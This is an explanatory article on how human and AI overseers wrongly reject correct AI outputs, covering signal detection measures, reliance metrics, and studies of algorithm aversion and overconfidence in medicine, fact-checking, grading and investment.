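# When overseers wrongly reject correct AI outputs and what that costs

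## What a wrong rejection is and how it is measured

People and AI models now check much of the work that AI systems produce. For example, a physician reads a diagnosis that software has proposed, or one language model grades another's answers. The person or model that decides whether to accept an output is its overseer. Accepting a wrong output is a false acceptance, and rejecting a correct one is a false rejection. Lawmakers have worried more about false acceptance. The European Union's AI Act warns human overseers of automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine, and names no other psychological bias. False rejections are also harder to notice, because people seldom find out whether a discarded answer was correct.

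In a simple example from an experiment on medical advice, a member of the public looks at a table of ten non-specific symptoms and decides that the patient has influenza. A screening tool then diagnoses dengue fever, which matches the patient's record. The person can change the answer but stays with influenza. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) gave 46 people in the United Kingdom 120 trials of this form, half of them with a tool trained on equal numbers of colds, influenza and dengue, and half with a tool trained mostly on dengue. Both tools were right in half of the cases. When a participant was wrong at first and the tool was right, the participant switched to the right answer 55% of the time with the balanced tool and 12% of the time with the skewed one. Von Felten and colleagues favour the explanation that people noticed the skew and stopped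 listening to the tool, even when it was right.

### The four outcomes

An output is either correct or flawed, and the overseer either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible results.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is flawed | Correct rejection (rate H) | False acceptance (rate 1 − H) |
| Output is correct | False rejection (rate F) | Correct acceptance (rate 1 − F) |

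H is the share of flawed outputs that the overseer rejects, and F, the false rejection rate, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. F is easily confused with the share of rejections that are mistaken, which changes with the proportion of correct to flawed outputs. An overseer who rejects 16 of every 100 correct outputs has an F of 0.16 whether there are ten flawed outputs or a thousand.

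Researchers have not settled on a name for F. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines AI overseers, calls it the false-alarm rate. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which tests 14 AI judges that handle images as well as text, abbreviates it to IRR. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calls it the false-reject rate. The judge in that study marks short answers against a checklist of ten elements, and the rate is the share of elements present in an answer that the judge marks absent. Rates for elements and for whole answers can differ widely, so a false rejection rate means little unless one knows what the overseer was accepting or rejecting. Suppose a judge misses 5% of the elements that are present, independently of one another, and an answer needs all ten to pass. An answer that contains all ten then fails about 40%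 of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### Sensitivity and criterion

H and F each depend on both an overseer's skill at telling good work from bad and their readiness to reject work. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. They define sensitivity as how well people can detect errors, and response bias as people's tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence.

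The model behind the theory is easy to draw. Each output gives the overseer some impression of trouble, a point on a line that runs from "looks fine" to "looks wrong". Flawed outputs land further along the line on average, but the two groups overlap, so no cut separates them perfectly. The overseer picks a threshold and rejects whatever falls beyond it. If the two groups form bell curves of equal width, then, in the definitions that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives, sensitivity (d') is the distance between the curves in units of their spread, and the criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. Two observed rates are enough to recover both:

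d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a share into a distance from the centre of a bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas follow from placing the midpoint at zero, with the peak of the correct outputs at −d'/2 and the peak of the flawed ones at +d'/2. If the threshold is at c, the share of flawed outputs rejected, H, satisfies z(H) = d'/2 − c, and the share of correct outputs rejected, F, satisfies z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(F) = d', and adding them gives z(H) + z(F) = −2c.

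Consider two overseers, A and B, who review the same kind of work.

| | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy, half of outputs correct | Accuracy, 90% of outputs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 0.93 | 0.16 | 2.47 | −0.24 | 88.5% | 84.9% |
| Overseer B | 0.98 | 0.34 | 2.47 | −0.82 | 82.0% | 69.2% |

A and B have the same sensitivity, so B's lower accuracy comes from its different threshold. A rejects an output once it looks about one standard deviation worse than a typical correct one, while B needs only 0.41 of a standard deviation. B is more suspicious than A but just as able to spot errors, so a course in spotting errors would address a deficiency B does not have. If B kept the same sensitivity and moved the threshold to the midpoint (c = 0), accuracy on an even mix would rise to about 89%. Another weakness of accuracy as a measure is that it changes with the mix of outputs.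 In the last column, it falls for both overseers when a larger share of the outputs is correct, even though neither overseer has changed.

The sign of a published c depends on which response the researchers treat as the "yes". *Beyond Accuracy* uses rejection, as the formulas above do, so a more negative c means the overseer rejects more readily. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* uses acceptance. This reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d', so overseer B's c would be +0.82 under that convention.

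Small samples cause a different problem, because an overseer who catches all five errors in a test has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how well people work with AI, recommends adding one half to the count of hits and one to the number of errors, which turns five out of five into 5.5/6, or 0.92. It also recommends estimating sensitivity across several test items. The assumption of equal widths is harder to repair. If flawed outputs vary more in appearance than correct ones, changing only the threshold will also change the computed d', and this can't be detected from a single pair of rates.

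Peh and colleagues point out that a test that counts only caught errors gives a perfect score to an overseer who rejects everything. Their remedy is to plant true but surprising statements beside the errors and give overseers credit for not rejecting them.

Accuracy figures alone can hide an interface's effect on people's judgments. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone. Others got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without supporting material, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d') differed significantly between the groups, though this doesn't prove that they were equal. But compared with people working alone, the three groups that saw a recommendation had a criterion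 0.19 to 0.34 lower, while the group with exploration tools had a similar one. The lower criterion means that people were readier to say a theme was present, not that they were more or less ready to reject the AI. Knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion.

### When people judge first and then see the advice

Many experiments have people answer alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed, 20 used some version of this procedure. Its attraction is that it reveals what the person would have done without the machine. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on it:

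- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct, the share in which the person switches to the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person holds on to the right answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect overseer would score 1 on each. Both measures exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. The 55% and 12% in the dengue experiment are values of relative AI reliance. Relative self-reliance rose from 0.58 with the balanced tool to 0.75 with the skewed one, so people using the skewed tool rejected more good advice but also more bad advice.

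Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on a task in which 199 people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. In the group that saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 71.87% and relative AI reliance was 29.59%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. However, participants switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (about 28% of cases) as when it was right (about 30%). Converting these to rejection rates gives a d' of roughly 0.04, which means almost no ability to tell good advice from bad, and a c of about −0.56. The high self-reliance therefore seems to reflect mostly a general reluctance to change one's mind. This is perhaps unsurprising, since people do little better than chance on these reviews, but it is a good reason to always quote the two measures together.

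One minus relative AI reliance is a kind of false rejection rate, but it differs from F in the earlier table because it covers only correct outputs that the person initially disagreed with. Suppose a person sees 100 correct outputs and would have got 60 of them right alone. If they switch to the AI's answer in 30% of the other 40 cases and never abandon a right answer they shared with the AI, they reject 28 correct outputs. F is then 28%, while one minus relative AI reliance is 70%. Because the same behaviour produces both figures, F from one study cannot be compared with one minus relative AI reliance from another.

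Schemmer and colleagues also acknowledge that committing to an answer first may anchor people to it, and they suspect that this contributed to the low rate of switching in their data. An overseer who sees the AI's output straight away, as most do at work, might reject it less often.

### Rejection, aversion, under-reliance and refusal

A false rejection occurs when an overseer turns down a correct output, whatever the reason. One possible cause is algorithm aversion, which means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. To establish aversion, an experimenter has to present the same advice under both labels. The participant who dismissed the dengue diagnosis might also have dismissed it from a physician, in which case aversion played no part. An overseer who is averse to algorithms will also reject some flawed outputs, and those rejections are correct.

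Under-reliance means following an AI less than its accuracy warrants over many cases, whatever the reason. A person can make false rejections without under-relying. Suppose a person gets 70% of cases right alone, the AI gets 40% right, and nothing in the AI's answers shows which ones are correct. The person does best to ignore the AI altogether, as Schemmer and colleagues conclude for any case in which errors are random and the AI is worse on average. Ignoring the AI is not under-reliance here, but it still produces a false rejection each time the AI is right and the person is wrong. If the AI instead got 90% right under the same conditions, a policy of overruling it would be under-reliance, even on occasions when the overruled output was wrong.

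The literature does not consistently follow this usage. Raees and Papangelis define under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so it is judged case by case, and they find that different schools of research count different cases. If someone starts with the right answer, gets the same answer from the AI and then switches to a wrong one, the traditional scheme counts this as under-reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues' scheme leaves it out.

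Overseers also refuse outputs for reasons that have little to do with the content. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have received large numbers of AI-written security reports, most of them worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, told the Linux news site LWN that one report in six used to describe a real flaw, but that the figure had fallen to one in 20 or 30. He also ended curl's rewards for security reports, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python programming language, advised maintainers to reply briefly to a report they suspect is AI-generated and close it, as quoted in ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*.

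If a project closes a batch of reports unread and one in 20 is genuine, 95% of its rejections are right, but its false rejection rate is 100% because it rejected every genuine report. The decision may still be entirely reasonable, since each report takes two to eight hours to examine, according to an estimate that Axios quotes. A rejection is false if the output was correct, but it can still be justified given what the overseer knew and the resources they had. Whether it is justified also depends on the quality of the reports, so a rule that made sense for the submissions of 2025 needs review whenever the tools that write them improve.

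### Hard cases

Some outputs reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension of the usual scheme that allows for a correct prediction with an incorrect explanation, and the reverse. Whether rejecting a right answer with bad reasoning is a false rejection depends on what the overseer had to approve. If the overseer had to approve a diagnosis, rejecting a correct one is a false rejection even if its rationale is poor. In a mathematical proof or a legal opinion, the reasoning is part of the product, so rejecting it for bad reasoning is correct. Experimenters have to settle this before counting false rejections, and should expect that overseers won't keep the answer and the reasoning separate. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people scrutinized an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion, so overseers may reject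 flawed reasoning mainly when they already disliked the conclusion.

Rejecting a correct output is a false rejection even if nobody could verify the output and any careful overseer would have rejected it, because correctness does not depend on anyone's evidence. Outside the laboratory, such rejections go unnoticed unless later events show that the output was correct. Experimenters therefore use material whose truth they control, such as hotel reviews that they know to be fake or short answers that they wrote to contain certain elements, so measured rates come mostly from tasks with clear answers. For personal and moral advice there may be no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* also observes, and the notion of a false rejection does not apply where nothing makes the output correct.

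An overseer may also reject correct work on grounds of policy. Peh and colleagues count it as a false alarm when a candidate holds up or cancels work that breaks no written rule. A candidate with misgivings should instead raise them with the person whose decision it is. This standard works well when the rule is part of the task, because code that runs perfectly but breaches the client's security policy is not acceptable. It works less well when the rule concerns where the work came from. A software project that bans AI-written reports could discard reports of real vulnerabilities and still claim a false rejection rate of zero, because the ban makes those reports unacceptable by definition. It is safer to record separately whether the work followed the rules and whether its content was right, so that a policy can't hide false rejections.

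### When the answer key is wrong

Every rate in this section depends on a reference label that marks each output as correct or flawed. If a flawed output is labelled correct, rejecting it counts as a false rejection. Suppose an overseer rejects 5% of truly correct outputs and 90% of truly flawed ones, and 10% of the outputs labelled "correct" are in fact flawed. The measured false rejection rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90%, or 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate. A more accurate overseer, who rejected every flawed output and the same 5% of correct ones, would have an even higher measured rate of 14.5%.

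Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *NewsBench*, which benchmarks AI answers to questions about the news. An AI judge with internet access checked individual factual claims, and specialist fact-checkers supplied the reference labels. The judge seemed too ready to reject, because it marked as false a number of claims that the experts had labelled true. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 of these disputed verdicts. In 60% of them, the judge had been right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous, with an identifiable technical or evidentiary fault. For instance, one claim stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. After adding the "false" verdicts on which the judge and experts had agreed, Wilde and colleagues conclude that roughly 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. Together,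 these percentages imply that about 37% of the judge's rejections looked mistaken under the original labels, compared with 15% after the review.

The labelling rule is part of the explanation. The experts marked a claim "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicted it and marked everything ambiguous as "true", so a judge with a stricter standard was bound to wrongly reject some borderline claims. The experts themselves agreed only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha on the test claims was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level. Most of their disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard (the criterion, in signal detection terms), not about the facts. For example, they disagreed about whether the evidence supported the words "most states" in a claim about the United Nations.

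The 85% figure, however, combines flags that were right with flags that were merely arguable, so it does not give the share of labels that were wrong. The second review also covered only claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had passed. It could show that some apparent false rejections were correct, but it could not find others, for example among claims that both the judge and the experts had called false. A fairer audit would also re-examine a sample of claims where the two agreed, and would report ambiguous items separately.

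The dengue diagnosis that opened this section has a similar weakness. The recorded diagnosis was dengue because von Felten and colleagues had generated their patients by computer, 100,000 for each disease. But the participants had read that dengue was very rare, with six locally acquired cases in Europe. Influenza was the more likely diagnosis for a European patient with unspecific symptoms, yet the scoring still counts that answer as a failure to take good advice. Some of the gap between 12% and 55% may therefore reflect participants sensibly using what the experimenters had told them.

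## Distrust of algorithms and overconfidence in one's own judgment

The participants who stuck with influenza in the dengue experiment had some reason to doubt the tool, but in many other experiments people overrule a machine that is plainly more accurate than they are. The two main explanations are that people underestimate the machine or overestimate themselves. The difference matters because proof of an AI's accuracy might persuade someone who doubts the AI, but it won't persuade someone who already believes that the AI is good and that they are better.

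### What a disagreement implies

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, an AI answers the same questions correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34. The AI will be right in about 27 of these (100 × 0.9 × 0.3) and the person in about 7 (100 × 0.1 × 0.7). The AI is therefore right in about 79% of their disagreements.

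Now suppose the person believes that their own accuracy is 92%. Out of 100 questions, they expect 7.2 in which the AI is right and they are wrong (0.9 × 0.08), and 9.2 in which they are right and the AI is wrong (0.1 × 0.92). They put the AI's chance of being right in a disagreement at 7.2 out of 16.4, or 44%, so they overrule it, which is logical given their mistaken belief. If they overrule the AI in every disagreement, they reject 27 of its 90 correct answers, a false rejection rate of 30%, and their final accuracy is 70% instead of the 90% they would get by always accepting the AI's answer.

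Distrust of the AI can lead to the same place. If the person knows that their own accuracy is 70% but thinks the AI's is only 65%, they again put the AI's chance at 44%. The general formula, with a for the AI's accuracy and p for the person's, is:

odds that the AI is right in a disagreement = a/(1 − a) × (1 − p)/p

People who underrate the AI's accuracy or overrate their own will both think the AI is less likely to be right when they disagree with it, so the fact that someone overruled it doesn't show which mistake they made. Tests for algorithm aversion can separate the two by comparing how people respond to the same advice when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm or from a person. The label doesn't change people's opinion of their own judgment, so any difference in their response must come from what they think of the source.

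### Losing confidence after seeing an algorithm err

The term for distrust of algorithms comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In three of the paper's five studies, participants acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read a summary of each applicant's file, with items such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates. In the other two studies, participants ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's for students and 90–97% larger for states.

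Four of the studies varied what participants saw before the paid round. One group saw the model's forecasts next to the true outcomes, another made forecasts and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The human forecasts were the participant's own in most of the studies and an earlier participant's in the last.

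In all four studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Seeing the human perform did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human, even though the human made larger errors. Confidence ratings followed the same pattern. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. Average confidence in one's own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had watched only themselves, but this difference was not significant.

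People who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it make forecasts, even though the model had outperformed the human in 83% of cases. When Dietvorst and colleagues excluded those who had seen the human do better, the difference remained significant in three of the four studies. They conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

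Some of their results fit the second explanation better, however. In one study, they made success easier for some participants by paying them for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. These participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 3.20, compared with 2.67 under stricter rules, while confidence in the model hardly differed. Fewer participants chose the model under the easier rule, and in a statistical analysis, their confidence in themselves explained the effect. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves, although this comparison is between separate studies.

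The experiments also differ from most oversight work. For the student forecasts, people made one choice that covered ten forecasts, and they couldn't adjust the model's output. Their choice shows which forecaster they preferred to rely on, but not which correct outputs they would reject. The human's forecasts also differed from the model's, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the word "algorithm".

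### When people prefer the algorithm

In the 2015 paper's control groups, where nobody had seen the model err, participants chose the model more often than the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point this out in *Algorithm appreciation* and complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general aversion to algorithms. Their own experiments gave people identical advice under two labels. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (the true weight was 164), and could then revise their guess. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants.

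Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance between their first guess and the advice. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for advice from other participants. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would thus go up to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on the people's. Forecasts of song rankings and of romantic attraction gave similar results. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected the opposite.

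Participants gave even the algorithm's advice too little weight. One randomly chosen stranger's guess should usually get a weight of about 0.5, and this advice was the average of 415 guesses, so it deserved more. People can therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still under-rely on it. Studies of advice from humans have long found that people move only about a third of the way towards it, so Logg and colleagues ask whether earlier experiments measured distrust of algorithms or only people's excessive trust in themselves. In their own data, the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. It also weakened among national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. They gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

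Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to reconcile the two bodies of work by pooling 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People favoured AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation when they thought it more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they favoured humans by about half a standard deviation. Guessing a weight from a photograph meets both conditions, whereas a patient who thinks their case is unusual may feel that a diagnosis meets neither. People also showed a stronger preference for AI in what they said than in what they did, so an overseer's stated enthusiasm for a tool is weak evidence that they will follow it.

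A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), covers two decades of experiments on consumers. On average, consumers resisted AI modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Zehnle and colleagues stress that resistance varies with context, changes quickly and often results from how researchers study it. We can infer little from this average about any particular overseer, especially since consumers choosing a service don't have an overseer's duty to check it.

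### Belief or dislike

Distrust can itself have two sources. Some people may believe that AI does worse work, while others may dislike choosing it even when they know its work is as good. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates the two with a simple model of how someone rates identical work by a human and an AI:

gap in ratings = w × (believed human ability − believed AI ability) + (dislike of AI − dislike of humans)

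The weight w that the evaluator puts on prior beliefs about the source shrinks as the quality of the work becomes easier to see. It is a half when the evidence in the work is as precise as the evaluator's prior expectation, and a tenth when the evidence is nine times as precise. Aversion that comes from beliefs should therefore fade when people can check the work, while aversion that comes from dislike should persist.

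Antoniou tested whether people judge answers differently when told that AI wrote them. In the study, 349 people in the United Kingdom judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and earned money for accuracy. Some read that economists had written the answers, some that AI chatbots had, and some read nothing about the source. The answers were the same regardless of the stated source. Half the participants got questions with definite mathematical answers, and the other half got questions that called for judgment. The human and AI labels made no significant difference in either group, so neither beliefs about AI nor dislike of it seemed to affect how people judged the answers.

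This is useful evidence against a universal aversion, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Only about 68 people saw each combination of label and question type. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou showed that any gap was smaller than 1.5 points. The score is the number of answers marked correct minus the number marked incorrect, and it ranges from −5 to +5. Changing one verdict moves it by two points, so a gap of 1.5 points equals 15 percentage points in the share of answers approved. The score also counts approvals of right and wrong answers equally, so it would stay the same if an AI label caused people to reject more correct answers and accept equally many more wrong ones.

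### When the reaction depends on the verdict

Experts may trust an AI for some kinds of conclusions but not others. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* describes four studies of investment decisions in financial technology, including two randomised experiments and a field study. The AI's advice significantly influenced experts' evaluations when it advised against an investment, but had no significant effect when it advised them to invest.

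The experts thought that the AI could apply explicit criteria but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge, such as a feel for whether a business will work. Failing one explicit criterion can be enough to rule out an investment, so they found the AI's negative verdicts believable. A positive verdict implied that the investment was sound on every criterion, including those they thought the AI couldn't assess. When the AI advised investing, they therefore examined the tacit criteria themselves and often came to a different view. Advice from humans did not produce the same asymmetry, which is evidence against explaining it as a simple fear of losses. The experts' rejections of the AI's advice to invest were mistaken only if the investments were good. But if the AI's positive and negative advice were equally accurate, experts like these would reject a far larger share of its correct recommendations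 to invest than of its correct warnings, and an average over the two would not show this difference.

Teachers, too, can be more accepting of a machine's unfavourable verdict. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the fair score. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. Some read that a colleague had given the score, and the rest read that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

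When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair score under the human label and 1.58 points under the AI label. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics increased the difference to 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the 5 was too lenient, the gaps were 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, and the difference was not significant.

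All the scores were wrong, so the experiment measures false acceptance and doesn't show how an AI label would affect false rejections. Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that professionals generally discount whatever comes from a machine. The teachers rated the AI well below the human colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness, but they corrected its harsh marks less than the colleague's. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the AI's perceived ability, because the teachers seemed to read harshness as a sign of competence. This explanation doesn't fit well with the AI's lower ratings for ability, which it received even in the harsh case. The teachers also gave these ratings after they had given their marks, so the marks may have influenced the ratings.

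### Physicians who saw the same accuracy under two labels

An expert who simply trusted their own judgment too much would resist new evidence from any source. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports an experiment that can test whether physicians do this. In it, 372 primary care physicians in Denmark assessed six written cases of suspected urinary tract infection. For each case, they estimated the probability of an infection, saw a test result and then estimated again. One group saw results from a urine dipstick, a chemical test strip they use routinely, and the other saw results from a hypothetical AI tool that works from patient records. The physicians read that each test catches 80% of infections and correctly clears 60% of patients without one.

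The dipstick moved the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI moved them by 7.6 points (41%) less. Most of the difference came from physicians who largely ignored the AI. In the AI group, 34% barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of the dipstick group. The physicians who used the AI responded to a positive result about as strongly as those who used the dipstick.

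The stated accuracy determines how much a physician's estimate should change. A positive result doubles the odds of an infection (0.8/0.4) and a negative result cuts them to a third (0.2/0.6), so a physician who starts at 50% should go up to 67% or down to 25%. The dipstick group came close to these figures. The AI group's average response would take the same physician up to 65% after a positive result, which is only slightly too low, but down only to 35% after a negative one. Physicians in the AI group were also 15 percentage points less likely than those in the dipstick group to drop a plan to prescribe antibiotics after a negative result.

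Huang and colleagues think training explains the difference between the two results. Medical schools teach that a negative result on this dipstick is more informative than a positive one, but physicians have no such rule for the AI. Physicians who ignored the AI tended to express general scepticism or complain that they couldn't see how it worked. Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Danish physicians seldom face it. The physicians who ignored the AI prescribed about as well as the others, so there is no sign that they were unusually bad doctors or good enough to do without help.

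This experiment is the clearest evidence here for distrust of algorithms. It assigned the labels at random, so the two groups of physicians should have been equally confident in their own judgment, and the near-correct use of the dipstick suggests that this confidence was not inflated. However, the AI was also unfamiliar, and physicians might have been just as cautious about a new laboratory test. Showing algorithm aversion in the strict sense would also require comparing the AI with a person giving the same advice, whereas this experiment compared it with a test strip. And because the fictional patients had no true diagnosis, the experiment shows that physicians relied on the AI less than its stated accuracy warranted, but not how often they rejected a correct result.

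### Fact-checkers who overrated their own evidence

The best evidence for the second explanation comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026). In its experiment, 1,501 people in the United States judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each participant judged 30 statements and earned money for accuracy. The screen showed an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true and a link to a web search. The AI was GPT-4o, which was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024 and had no internet access. Its estimates were calibrated, so about 80% of the statements it rated as 80% likely to be true were true. Participants knew this, and they saw the right answer after each statement, which overseers at work seldom do.

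Participants judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, and the AI alone would have got 73.3%. The totals are similar because participants did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI's estimate was 50%, which is no help, participants were right 62% of the time, so they had useful information of their own. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied the AI. In a follow-up experiment, people were right 78% of the time when the estimate was 81%, and 73% of the time when it was 24%. Copying the AI would have made them right 81% and 76% of the time, respectively.

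To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what people would have thought without the AI. Some statements in the follow-up came with no informative estimate, and people's answers to these showed how good their own evidence was. Agarwal and colleagues could then estimate how strongly people's conclusions responded to their own evidence and to the AI's, and compare both with the ideal response. Weighing everything correctly would have raised people's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only their overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their neglect of the AI (treating it as less accurate than it is) would have raised it by 0.1.

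Some of the same researchers had earlier found the reverse among professionals. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The two groups can be compared using a simple model that converts probabilities into log-odds, multiplies the AI's figure by one weight and the person's own by another, and adds the results. If the two sources are independent and both answers are equally likely at the outset, both weights should be 1. Suppose a person's own evidence gives a 70% chance that the answer is "no", and the AI gives an 80% chance that it is "yes". With both weights at 1, the combined chance of "yes" is about 63%.

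| | Weight on the AI | Weight on own evidence | Resulting probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 44% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 41% |

Both groups would overrule the AI when they should follow it, the fact-checkers because they give their own evidence much more weight than it deserves, and the radiologists because they largely ignore the AI. Telling the fact-checkers how accurate the AI is would therefore help little, because they already believe it is accurate.

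Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. The Danish physicians fit this idea, since they used the dipstick well and the AI badly. The Greek teachers, who deferred to the AI's harsh marks, fit it less well. The radiologists and fact-checkers also did different tasks, so the difference between them may not be due to expertise. The researchers did not plan the analysis of overconfidence in advance. It assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and that measures such as the time people took capture any drop in effort when they could see the AI's answer. People did spend about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50%, but the estimated effect on the quality of their evidence was small.

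### Which cases to leave to the AI

If people combined evidence correctly, taking a decision away from them would never improve accuracy, because they could always do at least as well as the AI by copying it. The fact-checkers did worse than the AI whenever it was confident. The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found lets the AI decide when its estimate is below 33% or above 69%, and leaves the cases in between to people, who also see the estimate. In the follow-up experiment, this policy was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case and saw the AI's estimate. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. A version that hid the estimate from people in the cases left to them, with slightly different cut-offs, was right 74.7% of the time, which was not significantly worse.

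When the AI is more accurate, the best policy sends fewer cases to people. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, with web search. On its own, the model judged 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. The best policy would send 13.9% of the statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would be right 86.7% of the time. If people decided every case after seeing the model's estimate, accuracy would be 83.0%, which is 3.4 points lower than the model's accuracy alone.

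These figures for the newer model are projections that assume people would react to a given estimate from GPT-5.6 Sol as the 2024 participants reacted to the same estimate from GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues also examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the answer key, and found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12. The model is therefore probably more accurate than 86.4%, and some of the cases that seem to need a human may not. The policy also treats false acceptances and false rejections as equally bad, which is more appropriate for Wikipedia trivia than for medicine.

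### When the simple calculation fails

The 79% in the opening calculation depends on the person and the AI making errors independently. People and AI systems often find the same questions hard, which changes the figure. If the person also misses every question that the AI misses, they disagree on only 20 questions out of 100, and the AI is right on all 20. If they never miss the same question, they disagree on 40, and the AI is right on 30 of them, or 75%, which is the lowest possible figure with accuracies of 90% and 70%. More generally, on yes-or-no questions the more accurate party is right in most disagreements, however the errors are related. With more than two possible answers, both parties can be wrong when they disagree, so the formula no longer applies. In the fact-checking experiment, the human and AI estimates were only weakly correlated after accounting for the truth (0.13 to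 0.20), so independence was a fair approximation there.

When an AI's output already reflects evidence that people have, they tend to count that evidence twice. In a second part of the Danish experiment, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. Some read on every screen that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, while others read that the results were independent. The first group should have moved their estimates 7.3 points less than the second, but both groups moved by about the same amount. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they knew.

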